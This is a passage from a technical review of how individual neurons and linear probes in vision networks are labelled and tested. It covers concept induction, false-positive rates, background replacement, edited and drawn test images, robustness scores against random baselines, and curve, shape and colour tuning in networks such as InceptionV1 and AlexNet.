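More recent work on naming neurons still often accepts a label based mainly on recall. In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) applied concept induction, which searches for a label by logical reasoning, to a layer of 64 neurons in a scene classifier. For each neuron, they collected images that activate it and images that don't. A program then searched a hierarchy of about two million Wikipedia categories for a description that fits the objects in the first set but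 not those in the second.

Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the method with a different network, InceptionV3, and a different collection of scenes. To test a label, they searched for it on Google Images, ran the results through the network, and confirmed the label if at least 80% of the images activated the neuron. They confirmed labels for 32 of the 64 neurons, compared with 19 in the earlier study.

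Images found with other labels often activated these neurons too, at rates from 23% for the "crosswalk" neuron to 78% for the "fence" neuron. Informedness is the activation rate for the neuron's own label minus this rate. The "dishwasher" neuron has the highest informedness, 0.72, since 96% of dishwasher images activate it and 25% of the others do. The "fence" neuron scores 0.21, with rates of 99% and 78%. A neuron that responds to nearly every image will pass an 80% recall test under almost any label.

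Sen Sarma and colleagues also tested whether each of the 32 neurons tends to activate more strongly for images of its concept than for other images. Twenty-nine did, including the "fence" neuron, which averaged 2.96 for fence images and 1.80 for the others. This is good evidence of selectivity, but it doesn't mean that a user can tell from the neuron's activation whether a picture contains a fence. The "cars" neuron was one of the three that failed, with averages of 1.66 and 1.59. Image searches for "city" or "crosswalk" probably return many pictures with cars in them, so the "cars" label may be better than these averages suggest.

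A higher threshold reduces the false alarms. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, measured this for the neurons in the original network. The "buffet" neuron activates for 33% of images without a buffet, but it exceeds a fifth of its maximum activation for only 12% of them and three fifths for fewer than 1%. Requiring several neurons to activate together also reduces false alarms. Three neurons labelled "skyscraper" each respond to between 52% and 70% of images without a skyscraper. All three respond together to only 29% of those images, and to 95% of images with a skyscraper. This supports the case for reading concepts from combinations of neurons.

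Dalal and colleagues then conclude that when the buffet neuron's activation exceeds a fifth of its maximum, the detection is wrong in at most about 12% of cases. This is a base-rate mistake in the opposite direction from the one about Monarchs. The 12% is the share of images without buffets that the neuron flags, but the user wants to know the share of flagged images that have no buffet. If 10 of 1,000 photographs show a buffet, the neuron flags about 122 of the other 990. It responds at all to only 84% of buffet images, so it flags at most eight or nine of the 10, and roughly 94% of its detections are wrong.

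### Probes trained without the object

Researchers usually test probes under more favourable conditions than single neurons, since they tend to report probe accuracy on equal numbers of images with and without the concept. A balanced set avoids the problem of rare classes, but a probe can still score well on it by detecting something that tends to accompany the object.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested for this in ResNet-50 with the false-positive probes mentioned earlier. They ran each original probe on additional images without its object and collected 50 that it wrongly flagged. They then trained a second probe with these as the positive examples and no images of the object. Its accuracy was 74%, compared with 81% for the original.

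The two concept vectors are also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that often appear in the same room, have a similarity of 0.44.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues take this as evidence that the original probes get much of their accuracy from things that appear alongside the object. The evidence is weaker for some concepts. Their examples of false positives for "dog" include other animals, and a probe trained on those images can learn to detect fur, eyes and legs. Dogs have these too, so the second probe is detecting part of what a dog looks like, even though its training images contain no dogs. The evidence is stronger for "building", where the sky seems to be an important cue.

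Some of the similarity between the vectors also comes from the procedure. The second probe's positive examples are images that score high along the original probe's vector. Training a probe to separate those images from ordinary ones will tend to produce a similar vector, whatever the original was detecting.

The accuracy result does not depend on either point. If a probe can reach 74% without having seen the object, 81% is poor evidence that a probe has learned to detect it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also removed the component that the two vectors share. Synthetic images designed to activate the "car" vector then contained much less road and vegetation. The same subtraction could damage a "dog" vector by removing features that dogs share with other animals.

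### Keeping the object and replacing the background

A more direct test is to keep the object and change everything around it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues do this by using pixel masks to replace the rest of each test photograph with a random image that does not contain the concept. The ordinary probes' accuracy falls from 0.829 to 0.551, where guessing would give 0.5. On a balanced test set, informedness is twice the accuracy minus 1, so it falls from 0.66 to 0.10.

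The object keeps its colour, shape and size, so the fall in accuracy can't come from a change in the object. But a horse moved from a pasture to a kitchen, for example, loses the grass, which may have raised its score, and gains a kitchen, which may lower it. The pasted object also has an unnatural outline. The test therefore can't show how much of the original accuracy came from the background. It does show that these probes are close to useless for recognising an object in an arbitrary setting, which a user would expect a probe named "horse" to do.

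The segmentation score measures where in the image a probe's response comes from. It uses the sum φ(h, w) from the mask-trained probes, which gives each cell's contribution to the output, and adds an equal share of the probe's offset, b / (H·W), to every cell. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues set negative values to zero, write the result as φ⁺, and calculate the share of its total that lies inside the object's mask:

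S = (sum of φ⁺ inside the mask) / (sum of φ⁺ over the whole map)

The ordinary probes average 0.161, so about 84% of their positive response lies outside the object. The score tends to be low when objects are small. If objects covered 15% of the picture on average, a response spread evenly over the whole image would score 0.15. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues give no such baseline, so the score is more useful for comparing probes than for judging one on its own. The score also measures only where the response falls in the feature map. Cells this late in ResNet-50 have very wide receptive fields, so a cell over the road can respond to the car beside it.

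The table compares the main recipes, including one that averages the logistic-regression vector and the mask-trained vector.

| Probe | Accuracy, original background | Accuracy, replaced background | Share of response on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Logistic regression, one weight per channel | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Difference of means, one weight per channel | 82.3% | 53.9% | 15.5% |
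| Mask-trained | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Mask-trained, one weight per channel | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |
| Average of both vectors, one weight per channel | 84.8% | 58.6% | 20.5% |

Using one weight per channel is the easiest way to improve logistic regression. It needs no extra labels and raises all three numbers, but the resulting probe can't represent a concept that depends on position.

The mask-trained probes keep the most accuracy when the background changes, but they are clearly worse on ordinary photographs. The probe for "car" also responds mostly to shiny metal, so it may respond differently to a matt car even if it responds to the car rather than the background. Averaging the two vectors keeps the accuracy on ordinary photographs and recovers some of the robustness to background changes, but it requires masks. Even the best probe is right only 61% of the time on photographs with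 replaced backgrounds.

Logistic regression and mask-trained probes kept improving with more training images, up to 250 positive and 250 negative, but the difference of means did not. If 99 of 100 car photographs include a road, the one without a road barely changes the average, so the road stays in the vector. Logistic regression can shift its boundary to fit that one photograph, so it should benefit more from a few pictures of cars in unusual places.

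## How is a detector's response to a changed attribute measured?

Measuring a detector's sensitivity to an attribute requires images in which one property of the object changes while everything else stays the same. Researchers get such images by drawing them, editing photographs, sorting existing photographs, or applying a standard transformation such as blurring. With each method, something besides the attribute can change too.

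### Drawn and rendered images

When a program draws the image, a number sets each property, and the researcher can change one number at a time. Plotting the detector's response against that number gives a tuning curve. The method comes from neuroscience, where researchers record a brain cell's response to lines at different angles. A flat curve means the detector is invariant to the property over the range tested, while a narrow peak means it responds only to certain values.

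A tuning curve can reveal changes that a comparison of two images would miss. Suppose a detector's response is 8 to a rendered car that faces left, 8 to one that faces right, and 2 to one that faces the camera. Someone who compared only left and right would wrongly conclude that the detector is invariant to viewpoint. The steps between tested values also have to be small, since barely visible changes to a drawn curve can shift a curve-detecting neuron's response by several standard deviations.

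Nicolson and colleagues built an image generator called Elements for experiments of this kind. Each image contains several simple shapes, and the program sets the colour, brightness, size, shape, texture, texture shift and position of each one. Researchers also choose which combinations appear in the training images, so they can know which properties a network must use to be accurate. But a network trained on Elements may work differently from one trained on photographs. Showing drawings to a network trained on photographs is also a problem, because the drawings' flat colours and empty backgrounds are unlike anything in its training set.

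Some properties change together even in a drawing. A tightly bent curve contains a wider range of edge directions than a gentle one, a larger shape covers more of the picture, and pure yellow is brighter than pure blue. A program can correct for brightness, but only if the researcher thinks to include that step.

### Edited photographs

Editing a photograph keeps the real scene and gives the researcher two images to compare. The comparison is cleanest when the edit doesn't require guessing what part of the scene looked like. For example, Pahde and colleagues added a timestamp to a photograph of a skin lesion and left the rest of the picture unchanged. Shrinking a dog is harder because the researcher has to fill in background that the camera never recorded.

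Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) built the *ImageNet-E* test set from 4,352 photographs of animals. They made 11 edited versions of each, changing the background or the animal's size, position or direction. To change the size, they cut out the animal with a mask, filled the hole with an inpainting model, rescaled the animal and put it back. Pasting it in left visible flaws, so they blended it into the scene with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. To check realism, they used the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when a set of images is statistically closer to real photographs, and found 50.6 for pasting and 32.6 for blending.

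Blending can also alter the background. More steps would hide the join better but change more of the scene, so Li and colleagues limit the number of steps. In this dataset, changing an object's "direction" means rotating the flat cut-out, so a dog photographed from the side is still seen from the side, but tilted.

Newer image editors follow written instructions such as "make the car grey", but they often change other things as well. Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, check for this automatically. They study models that answer questions about images, but the check would work for any pair of original and edited images. One model locates the object, another outlines it, and a program counts the changed pixels inside and outside the outline. An edit passes if more than 10% of the pixels inside and fewer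 than 30% of those outside have changed. They retry each failed edit once, which fixes about a fifth of the failures, and leave out the rest.

Those limits are loose for measuring a detector. An edit that repainted a car and altered a quarter of the street would pass, and if a "car" probe also responds to road, the altered street alone could change its response. Bader and colleagues were stricter with their generated bird images. They kept only 50 of every 500 images for each pairing of species and attribute, then had people check samples for unwanted changes.

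### Photographs that already differ

A researcher with labelled photographs can compare the detector's scores for red cars and grey cars without making any new images. The photographs are real, but they aren't matched, so the two groups can differ in more than colour. If red cars are more often sports cars, a detector that responds to low, wide bodywork will seem sensitive to red. A difference between the groups therefore shows that the attribute and the response are correlated, but doesn't establish that one causes the other.

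Generated images can still mislead if attributes other than the one being tested also vary. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, a language model plans the experiments and an image generator makes the pictures. The language model's first conclusion was that the detector gave higher scores to teddy bears in educational settings, but the highest scores came from images of a child interacting with the bear. The mistake was reasonable because pictures of classrooms often contain children.

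Taking photographs specifically for the test gives more control. For the ObjectNet dataset, workers photographed household objects at home, following instructions about how to pose them. Li and colleagues point out that these photographs differ from ImageNet's in more than pose, so a drop in performance could come from the pose or from the unfamiliar kind of picture.

Another option is to pair up similar photographs. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) notes that a handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3 also differ in things like style and stroke width, and that two images rarely match in all of them. It therefore takes equal numbers of images with each value of a concept and finds the one-to-one pairing π with the smallest total distance:

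π* = argmin Σₖ ‖eₖ − e′_π(k)‖

Here eₖ and e′_π(k) are the lists of numbers that a network produces for the two images in a pair.

Pairing alone does not remove other influences from the average. Suppose a detector gives 8 for every sports car and 4 for every van, regardless of colour. The red group has three sports cars and one van, and the grey group one sports car and three vans. The red vehicles average 7 and the grey ones 5, which looks like an effect of colour. The best pairing matches one sports car with a sports car and one van with a van, but it leaves two red sports cars paired with grey vans. The differences are 0, 0, 4 and 4, which still average 2. A one-to-one pairing uses every image once, so it can't change the group averages. The false effect disappears only when the researcher drops the two mismatched pairs.

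It is safer to use distances from a different network to decide which badly matched pairs to drop. If the distances come from the activations that the detector reads, a pair with a large response to colour may look like a bad match and get dropped too.

### Standard transformations

Altering images with a short program takes the least work of any design and is the easiest to repeat, because the program can flip, blur or grey any image in exactly the same way every time. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested probes with horizontal flips, greyscale, random noise and replaced backgrounds. Jang, Zaidi and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Transformations Across Categories*, tested single neurons with 12 transformations, including rotated hues, inverted contrast and thinning.

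Greyscale and noise preserve the scene's layout but affect the whole picture. Greying a photograph of a red car also greys the grass and the sky, so the change in the car's colour may not be what lowers the detector's score. Greying only the pixels inside the car's mask would be a better test. Size and viewpoint have similar problems, since enlarging a photograph also enlarges the background, and rotating it does not show a new side of the car. Standard transformations also cannot change an object's material, such as turning a wooden chair into a metal one.

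The result also depends on whether the training images included the transformation. Jang and colleagues trained networks on data that included transformed images of only some categories. When there were very few such categories, the networks classified transformed images from them almost perfectly, apparently because the transformation alone was enough to identify the category. A detector in such a network might respond to blur rather than to anything in the scene. When training on ImageNet, Jang and colleagues used only blur, high-pass filtering and two kinds of noise, because its photographs already vary in colour, size and orientation.

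### The change in the score

Let f(x) be a layer's activations for the original image and f(x′) its activations for the changed one. For a detector with vector **v**, the simplest measure is the change in the score:

**v** · f(x) − **v** · f(x′)

For a single neuron, this is the difference between its two activations. The size of the change means little by itself, even when **v** has length 1, because some detectors have a much wider range of scores than others. One solution is to compare the change with the effect of removing the object. The invented car detector gave 8 for the red car, 6 for the grey one and 1 for the empty road, so repainting the car had 2/7, or about 29%, of the effect of removing it.

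The number of yes-or-no answers that change depends heavily on how many test images happen to be near the cut-off for "yes". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out that a probability near 1 and one near 0.5 can both count as "yes". If the cut-off is a score of 5, the car that falls from 8 to 6 keeps its "yes", while another car that falls from 5.1 to 4.9 loses it, although its score changed by only a tenth as much. Yes-or-no answers are still worth reporting when they are all that a user sees.

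Probabilities can also hide changes in a detector's score. The sigmoid function turns a fall in the score from 8 to 6 into a fall in probability from 0.9997 to 0.9975, but it turns an equal fall in the score from 1 to −1 into a fall in probability from 0.73 to 0.27. Similarly, most neurons in these networks output zero whenever their weighted input is negative, so their output doesn't change when that input drops from −1 to −50. Researchers can avoid both problems by recording the value before the sigmoid or the neuron's activation function is applied.

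Jang and colleagues use a graded measure for neurons. If a neuron's activation is a for the original image and a′ for the transformed one, its invariance for that image is

h = 1 − |a′ − a| / (a′ + a)

If a neuron's activations for the two versions of an image are 8 and 6, h is 1 − 2/14, or 0.86. If the neuron is active for only one version, h is 0. The average of h includes only images that activate the neuron in at least one version, because a neuron that is inactive for both is "invariant" only because its feature is missing. In the networks studied, between 1% and 20% of images activate a typical neuron, so inactive cases would otherwise make up most of the average.

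Jang and colleagues counted a neuron as active if its activation was above a threshold. They chose the highest threshold at which switching off all the inactive neurons lost only about 1% of the network's accuracy. This was 5% of a neuron's maximum activation on ImageNet and 10% on a dataset of faces. An earlier measure was based on whether the transformed image stayed in the top 1% of a neuron's activations. Jang and colleagues found that even a top-20% cut-off leaves out neurons that contribute a lot to accuracy.

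### A robustness score for concept vectors

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues wanted a measure that always lies between 0 and 1. They write the change in activations as Δ**z** = f(x) − f(x′), scale **v** to length 1, and define robustness as

R = 1 − mean( |**v** · Δ**z**| / ‖Δ**z**‖ )

The mean is over the test images, and ‖Δ**z**‖ is the length of the change in activations. The fraction is the absolute cosine of the angle between this change and the concept vector **v**. R is 1 if the activations move only at right angles to **v**, which leaves the score unchanged, and 0 if they move only along **v**.

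Suppose a layer has two activations, and an edit changes them from **z** = (3, 2) to **z**′ = (2, 2.5). The difference **z** − **z**′ is (1, −0.5), and its length is √1.25, or about 1.118.

| | **v** = (0.6, 0.8) | **v** = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Score before the edit | 3.4 | 3 |
| Score after the edit | 3.2 | 2 |
| Change in score | 0.2 | 1 |
| R | 1 − 0.2/1.118 = 0.82 | 1 − 1/1.118 = 0.11 |

The detector with **v** = (0.6, 0.8) is more robust to this edit because the fall in one number and the rise in the other nearly cancel out in its score.

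R depends on the direction of Δ**z** but not on its length, which can be misleading. Suppose the edit also shifts a third number by 3, and the detector with **v** = (1, 0) gives that number no weight. Its score still changes by 1, but the length of Δ**z** rises to about 3.2, so R rises from 0.11 to 0.69. The detector then seems far more robust only because the edit changed a number that doesn't affect its score. Reporting the change in score alongside R would show that the detector's response stayed the same.

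### What a random direction would score

For ordinary probes on ResNet-50, R is 0.989 for flipping, 0.978 for noise, 0.982 for greyscale and 0.938 for replaced backgrounds. Almost any direction in a layer with many dimensions will have an R close to 1, so we can't conclude much about the probes from these values, which Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues call high.

To see why, fix a change Δ**z** and choose **v** at random from all directions in d dimensions. The squared cosines between Δ**z** and any d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so a random direction has an average squared cosine of 1/d. The cosine averages zero, which makes its standard deviation 1/√d. When d is large, its distribution is very close to normal, as follows from the exact formula for the angle between random directions that Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give. The average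 absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so

mean |cos| ≈ √(2/(πd))

At d = 10,000, the mean is about 0.008, so a random direction has an R of about 0.992. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues probed a part of ResNet-50 that normally outputs 2,048 channels of 7 × 7 cells, or 100,352 numbers. At that size, the mean is about 0.0025 and R is about 0.9975. Their paper doesn't include this baseline or the comparison in the last column below.

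| Change to the image | R for ordinary probes | 1 − R | 1 − R as a multiple of the random value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flip | 0.989 | 0.011 | about 4 |
| Greyscale | 0.982 | 0.018 | about 7 |
| Noise | 0.978 | 0.022 | about 9 |
| Replaced background | 0.938 | 0.062 | about 25 |

So the probes are less robust than a random direction to all four changes. The gaps are too large to be chance. In work on text search, *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) treats a cosine as meaningful if it is more than three standard deviations from zero. With 100,352 dimensions, that threshold is about 0.0095, and even the average cosine for flipping is above it.

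The accuracy results also suggest that 0.938 is not high, since the same kind of probe did little better than guessing when the background was different.

A detector can have a lower R than a random vector without being faulty. Photographs vary mainly along a small share of the layer's 100,352 dimensions, and a vector has to point partly along those to detect anything. A random vector has a nearly perfect R but detects almost nothing, so a high R is useful only if the detector also detects its concept.

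A fairer baseline would be a probe trained in the usual way on images with no concept in common. Nicolson and colleagues used both such vectors and random directions as benchmarks in a different test. It would also help to measure R for an edit that adds or removes the concept itself, for which a good detector should have a low value. Pahde and colleagues made nearly the same measurement when they took the cosine, with its sign, between concept vectors and the change in activations from adding a timestamp. If R for repainting a car were as low as R for removing it, the "car" probe would have a serious problem.

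Differences between probes are also easier to see in 1 − R, the average cosine. For replaced backgrounds, R rises from 0.938 with ordinary probes to 0.990 with mask-trained ones, while the average cosine falls from 0.062 to 0.010, about a sixth as large.

Probes with one weight per channel need a different baseline because they have only 2,048 free weights. For a random vector of this kind, R ranges from about 0.982, when the change is the same at every position on the map, to 1, when increases in some places cancel decreases in others. Flipping an image moves the same features to the other side, so the changes nearly cancel and the baseline is close to 1. The logistic-regression version of these probes has an R of 0.980 for noise, so it might be hardly more sensitive to noise than a random vector with the same restriction. Its R for flipping is 0.995, largely because it sums each channel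 over the map.

### Control edits and repeated edits

A detector's score can change because of the editor rather than the attribute. The software might soften the whole picture while repainting a car, for example. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, propose three tests of an editor, based on what has to be true of any correct "what if" image:

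- **Composition:** asking for the value that the image already has, such as turning a red car red, should change nothing.
- **Reversibility:** turning the car grey and then red again should restore the original.
- **Effectiveness:** after an edit to grey, the car should actually be grey.

Monteiro and colleagues measure the first two by the distance between images, but a researcher studying a detector can record its score at each stage. A red-to-red edit is a null edit, which leaves the attribute as it was, so any change after it must come from the editor. Monteiro and colleagues also repeat the null edit many times, feeding each output back in, so that small flaws build up until they are easy to see.

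Reversibility is harder to interpret. If the score returns to 8 when the grey car is changed back to red, the earlier fall to 6 probably didn't come from lasting damage such as lost detail. If the score doesn't return to 8, that may only be because the editor used a different shade of red, since the grey car doesn't show the original shade.

Effectiveness matters because a failed edit makes a detector look invariant. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that software that always returned the original image would get perfect scores for composition and reversibility. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) defines all three measures for diffusion-based editors and uses a trained model to check whether the attribute changed. Monteiro and colleagues warn that such a model can use shortcuts. If most grey cars in its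 training photographs were in cities, it might classify any car on a city street as grey.

Many editors also give a different result each time they run, so one edited image is weak evidence. Suppose a researcher runs each edit five times on the same photograph of a red car, with these invented results:

| Edit | Changes in the detector's score | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Red to red | −0.6, −0.2, −0.5, −0.4, −0.3 | −0.4 |
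| Red to grey | −2.2, −1.7, −2.1, −1.9, −2.1 | −2.0 |

Editing alone lowers the score by about 0.4, so the change to grey accounts for about −1.6. The two sets of results don't overlap, so random variation in the editor probably doesn't explain the difference. But all the results come from one photograph, and learning how the detector responds to grey cars in general requires testing many different cars.

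Comparing with null edits matters even more for measures that ignore the sign of the change, as R does. If null edits raise the score by 0.5 half the time and lower it by 0.5 the other half, the average change is zero but the average absolute change is 0.5. A detector that is invariant to colour would then appear to respond to it.

A null edit may also be too weak a control, because an editor with nothing to change may leave the picture almost untouched. In the photograph of a grey car in front of a red barn, the researcher could instead repaint a part of the barn about the same size as the repainted area of the car. If that changes the score as much as repainting the car does, the detector is not responding specifically to the car's colour.

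## How do single neurons respond when shape, orientation and colour are varied?

The most thorough test of single neurons is *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), which studies ten neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curves. All ten are in an early layer called 3b. Each responds most to curves at one orientation, and together they cover nearly all orientations. InceptionV1 was trained to sort photographs into classes such as dog breeds, and nothing in its training explicitly rewarded detecting curves. These neurons are well suited to study because curves are easy to draw and layer 3b is close enough to the pixels for researchers to trace a neuron's inputs back to the image.

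### One neuron on photographs

Most of the experiments with photographs use a single neuron, 3b:379. It is active for about 11% of the image patches in the dataset, and strong activations are exponentially rarer than weak ones. Its weighted input averages about −200, so it is normally far from firing. Cammarata and colleagues recorded this input before the network set negative values to zero, and looked at which patches produced each level.

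| Weighted input to 3b:379 | Typical image patches |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves at the preferred orientation |
| Weakly positive | Flawed curves, for example too flat or slightly turned |
| Near zero | Straight lines, patches without arcs, and some curves about 45° off |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45° off |

A curve at the wrong orientation therefore suppresses the neuron more than a patch with no curve does. The neuron's output is zero in both cases, so the difference is visible only in its value before the activation function.

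As a further check, Cammarata sorted over 800 image patches by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves more than 45° off the neuron's preferred orientation, and patches with no curve. The categories matched different ranges of activation well, and when the neuron fired strongly, the patch reliably contained a curve.

The sample included a fixed number of patches from each range of activation, which hides how rare strong responses are. When patches are weighted by how often they actually occur, most of those labelled as curves produce a weak response or none. The Monarch butterfly unit in AlexNet similarly combined high precision at its strongest activations with low recall. Cammarata and colleagues did not report recall for 3b:379 because labelling errors would dominate it. Weak responses are so common that mislabelling even a small share of those patches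 could produce more false "curves" than real ones.

Cammarata and colleagues instead weighted each patch by how strongly it activates the neuron. If a neuron's activation is 1 for each of 90 patches and 30 for each of 10 others, those 10 patches supply 300 of the total 390, or 77%. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves supply 55% of the activation of 3b:379. They attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. Some labelling errors are likely, since after labelling hundreds of curves Cammarata began to see afterimages and could no longer tell faint curves from illusions.

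When a photograph is rotated, each neuron's response follows a bell-shaped curve that peaks at the neuron's preferred orientation. As one neuron's response fades, another's grows.

### Drawn curves and angles

Cammarata and colleagues drew their own curves, varying the orientation and radius, because photographs aren't labelled with the radius of a curve and the curves in them tend to belong to particular objects. For example, many of the photographs that most strongly activate neuron 3b:379 show clocks.

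The best drawings activated the neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average for the dataset. It responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and changing a curve's colour or filling it in made little difference. The neuron was much more sensitive to orientation, although less so for tightly bent curves, which contain a wider range of edge directions. It even responded partially to a straight edge, which is a curve with an infinite radius, within a narrow band of orientations.

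The response to edges suggests that any shape with a line in the right direction might activate the neuron. To test this, Cammarata and colleagues drew angles made of two straight arms. The neuron responded when either arm lined up with part of its preferred curve, and most strongly when both did. When the researchers rounded the corner step by step into an arc, the peak response rose at each step, so the neuron responds most strongly to a curve.

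The main evidence against a simple account of the neuron also comes from these drawings, where barely visible changes to a curve can shift the response by several standard deviations. A fall from 24 standard deviations to 19 would still leave a very strong response, but an equal fall from a weaker starting point could stop the neuron from firing. Cammarata and colleagues found similar fragility in edge detectors as early as the network's second layer. They varied only two properties of the curve, so they suspect that changing individual pixels could disrupt the response even more.

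### Causality, generality and purity

Calling 3b:379 a curve detector implies several claims, which Cammarata and colleagues defend separately. The first, which they call causality, is that the neuron responds to curves themselves rather than to something that often accompanies them, like clocks. The drawings are good evidence for this, because they contain curves and no clocks. Cammarata and colleagues also used an optimisation program to create images that activate the neuron as strongly as possible. It produced curves every time, even when they set it to favour varied images.

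In a follow-up, *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues used InceptionV1's weights to work out how it detects curves, then built artificial curve neurons by hand on the same principles. These respond to drawn curves much as the natural ones do, across a range of radii and orientations. This makes the causal claim the best supported of the three. That claim covers only what activates the neurons, not whether InceptionV1 needs curve detectors to classify a photograph.

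Overall, the neuron responds to many kinds of curve, whatever their radius, colour, brightness or texture. This generalisation is less reliable for any particular curve, because a tiny change in orientation or radius can have a larger effect than a change of colour. However, the optimised images have bright, opposite hues on the two sides of the curve, which suggests that the neuron responds more strongly to a colour contrast across the boundary, even if the particular colours hardly matter.

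Purity, the claim that the neuron has no meaningful second function, has the weakest support. Hand-labelling the patches would probably have revealed a common second function but could easily have missed a rare one. For patches labelled as having no curve, Cammarata and colleagues drew pictures of the features in the previous layer that had affected the neuron, and many showed subtle curves. This check is partly circular because the neuron's main inputs are features that help detect curves, so a picture made from those inputs is likely to contain curved lines whatever the patch showed.

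Other neurons in the layer are less selective. "Double curve" neurons respond to curves at two very different angles, and they partly fill the gaps between the orientations covered by the ten curve detectors. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the layer and tested its directions with the same kind of drawings. Some directions matched known curve neurons, and others responded to curves in the gaps.

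One double-curve neuron split mainly into two single-curve directions and one double-curve direction. Gorton suspected that the double-curve direction was an error and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on using many directions at once. In these, the double-curve response shrank and the single-curve responses grew. Gorton describes the work as a very early report with selected examples, but it suggests that testing only neurons may miss some of the orientations that the layer represents.

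### Shape tuning in AlexNet

Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, tested 22,096 units in AlexNet with a set of 362 drawings, which show 51 simple closed shapes at up to eight rotations each. The drawings came from experiments on V4, a middle stage of the monkey visual system, where many cells respond to a certain curvature at a certain place on an object's outline.

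Pospisil and colleagues described each unit's preference with two bell curves, one for the curvature c of a piece of outline and one for its angle a around the centre of the shape:

score = exp( −(c − μ_c)² / 2σ_c² ) × exp( −(a − μ_a)² / 2σ_a² )

Here μ_c and μ_a are the preferred curvature and angle, and σ_c and σ_a describe how far each can vary before the score falls. A piece of outline scores highly only if its curvature and angle are both close to the preferred values.

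Unit 113 of the second convolutional layer responds most strongly to a sharp corner pointing to the upper left, at 135°, with a σ_a of 23°. If the corner moves 45° around the shape, its score is multiplied by exp(−45² / (2 × 23²)), or about 0.15. The model's predictions correlate at 0.78 with the unit's actual responses to the 362 drawings, so they account for about 61% of the variation in those responses.

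Two controls show that such fits do not arise automatically. The correlation was above 0.07 for 99% of units with the real responses, but below 0.07 for 99% of units when Pospisil and colleagues shuffled each unit's responses among the drawings. In an untrained network with random weights, only about 14% of units had a correlation above 0.5, and none matched the highest values in the trained network. Training therefore accounts for much of the shape tuning, including the strongest examples.

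The drawings don't show what a unit responds to in a photograph, so Pospisil and colleagues also searched 50,000 photographs for the patches that most activated the best-fitted units. Unit 113 responded most to lines at one orientation, which explains its preference for drawings with long edges leading to a point at the upper left. Other well-fitted units in that layer responded to surface textures as readily as to the edges of objects.

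In the third to fifth layers, the best patches more often showed part of an object's outline. One fifth-layer unit responded to upward points such as wolf ears and steeples, and another to the rounded tops of white dogs' heads. A unit can therefore fit the curvature model well without detecting object outlines. The results also leave out many units that drawings like these can't describe. Across the network, 13% of units responded to none of the drawings and another 7% to only one.

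### Colour tuning and opponency

A unit is colour-opponent if some colours excite it and others inhibit it. Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020) tested for this in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* by presenting colours from the whole hue circle in one-degree steps, with saturation and lightness fixed. They used each unit's response to a black image as its baseline, and counted the unit as opponent if at least one hue raised its response above the baseline and at least one lowered it below.

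For example, a unit that subtracts the green value of a pixel from the red value gives +1 for red, −1 for green and 0 for black, so it is opponent. A unit that adds the red, green and blue values can never respond less than it does to black, so it is not opponent. Its hue tuning curve is still uneven, because pure yellow combines full red with full green and scores 2, while pure red scores 1. This unit responds to the total amount of light, so its hue curve alone would be misleading. Comparing with black avoids this mistake, but Harris and colleagues count even the smallest crossing of the baseline, so their figures include units with very weak opponency.

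Researchers trained 2,490 networks under nine sets of conditions. Most were small, with two convolutional layers followed by up to four more, and learned to classify tiny photographs into ten classes. The second layer was a bottleneck with between 1 and 32 channels. When it had only one channel, that channel was colour-opponent in nearly all the networks. When the bottleneck was narrow, units in the next layer tended to be non-opponent. The most common opposition was between green and magenta.

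Most of the colour-opponent units were also opponent for striped grey patterns, so responses to colour and to spatial pattern were linked. Harris and colleagues separated them by changing the training images:

- Networks with ordinary random starting weights had no opponent units, so training produces the opponency.
- When the red, green and blue channels of the training images were in random order, most colour opponency disappeared, but opponency for striped patterns remained.
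- Networks trained to read house numbers had less colour opponency, as one would expect if colour is little help in recognising a digit.
- When every hue in the training images shifted by 90°, a group of units that had preferred orange and red came to prefer green.

The results for larger photographs are less clear. Networks trained on ImageNet had fewer opponent units, but they classified only 5% to 20% of images correctly. Networks trained on the simpler task of distinguishing six kinds of scene reached up to 80% accuracy and had many more opponent units. These experiments don't establish how common colour opponency is in an accurate ImageNet classifier.

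### Tests on newer networks

Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and can combine information from distant patches from the first layer, also contain curve detectors. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports features in the second layer of one transformer that each respond most strongly to curves at a specific angle and together cover the full range of angles.

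Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, tested transformers from several families with striped patterns at 36 orientations. They used four positions of the stripes and five stripe widths, making 720 patterns for each network. For most of the unit-level results, a unit was a direction from a sparse autoencoder. Its selectivity for orientation θ is

S = |Σ r(θ) · e^(2iθ)| / Σ r(θ)

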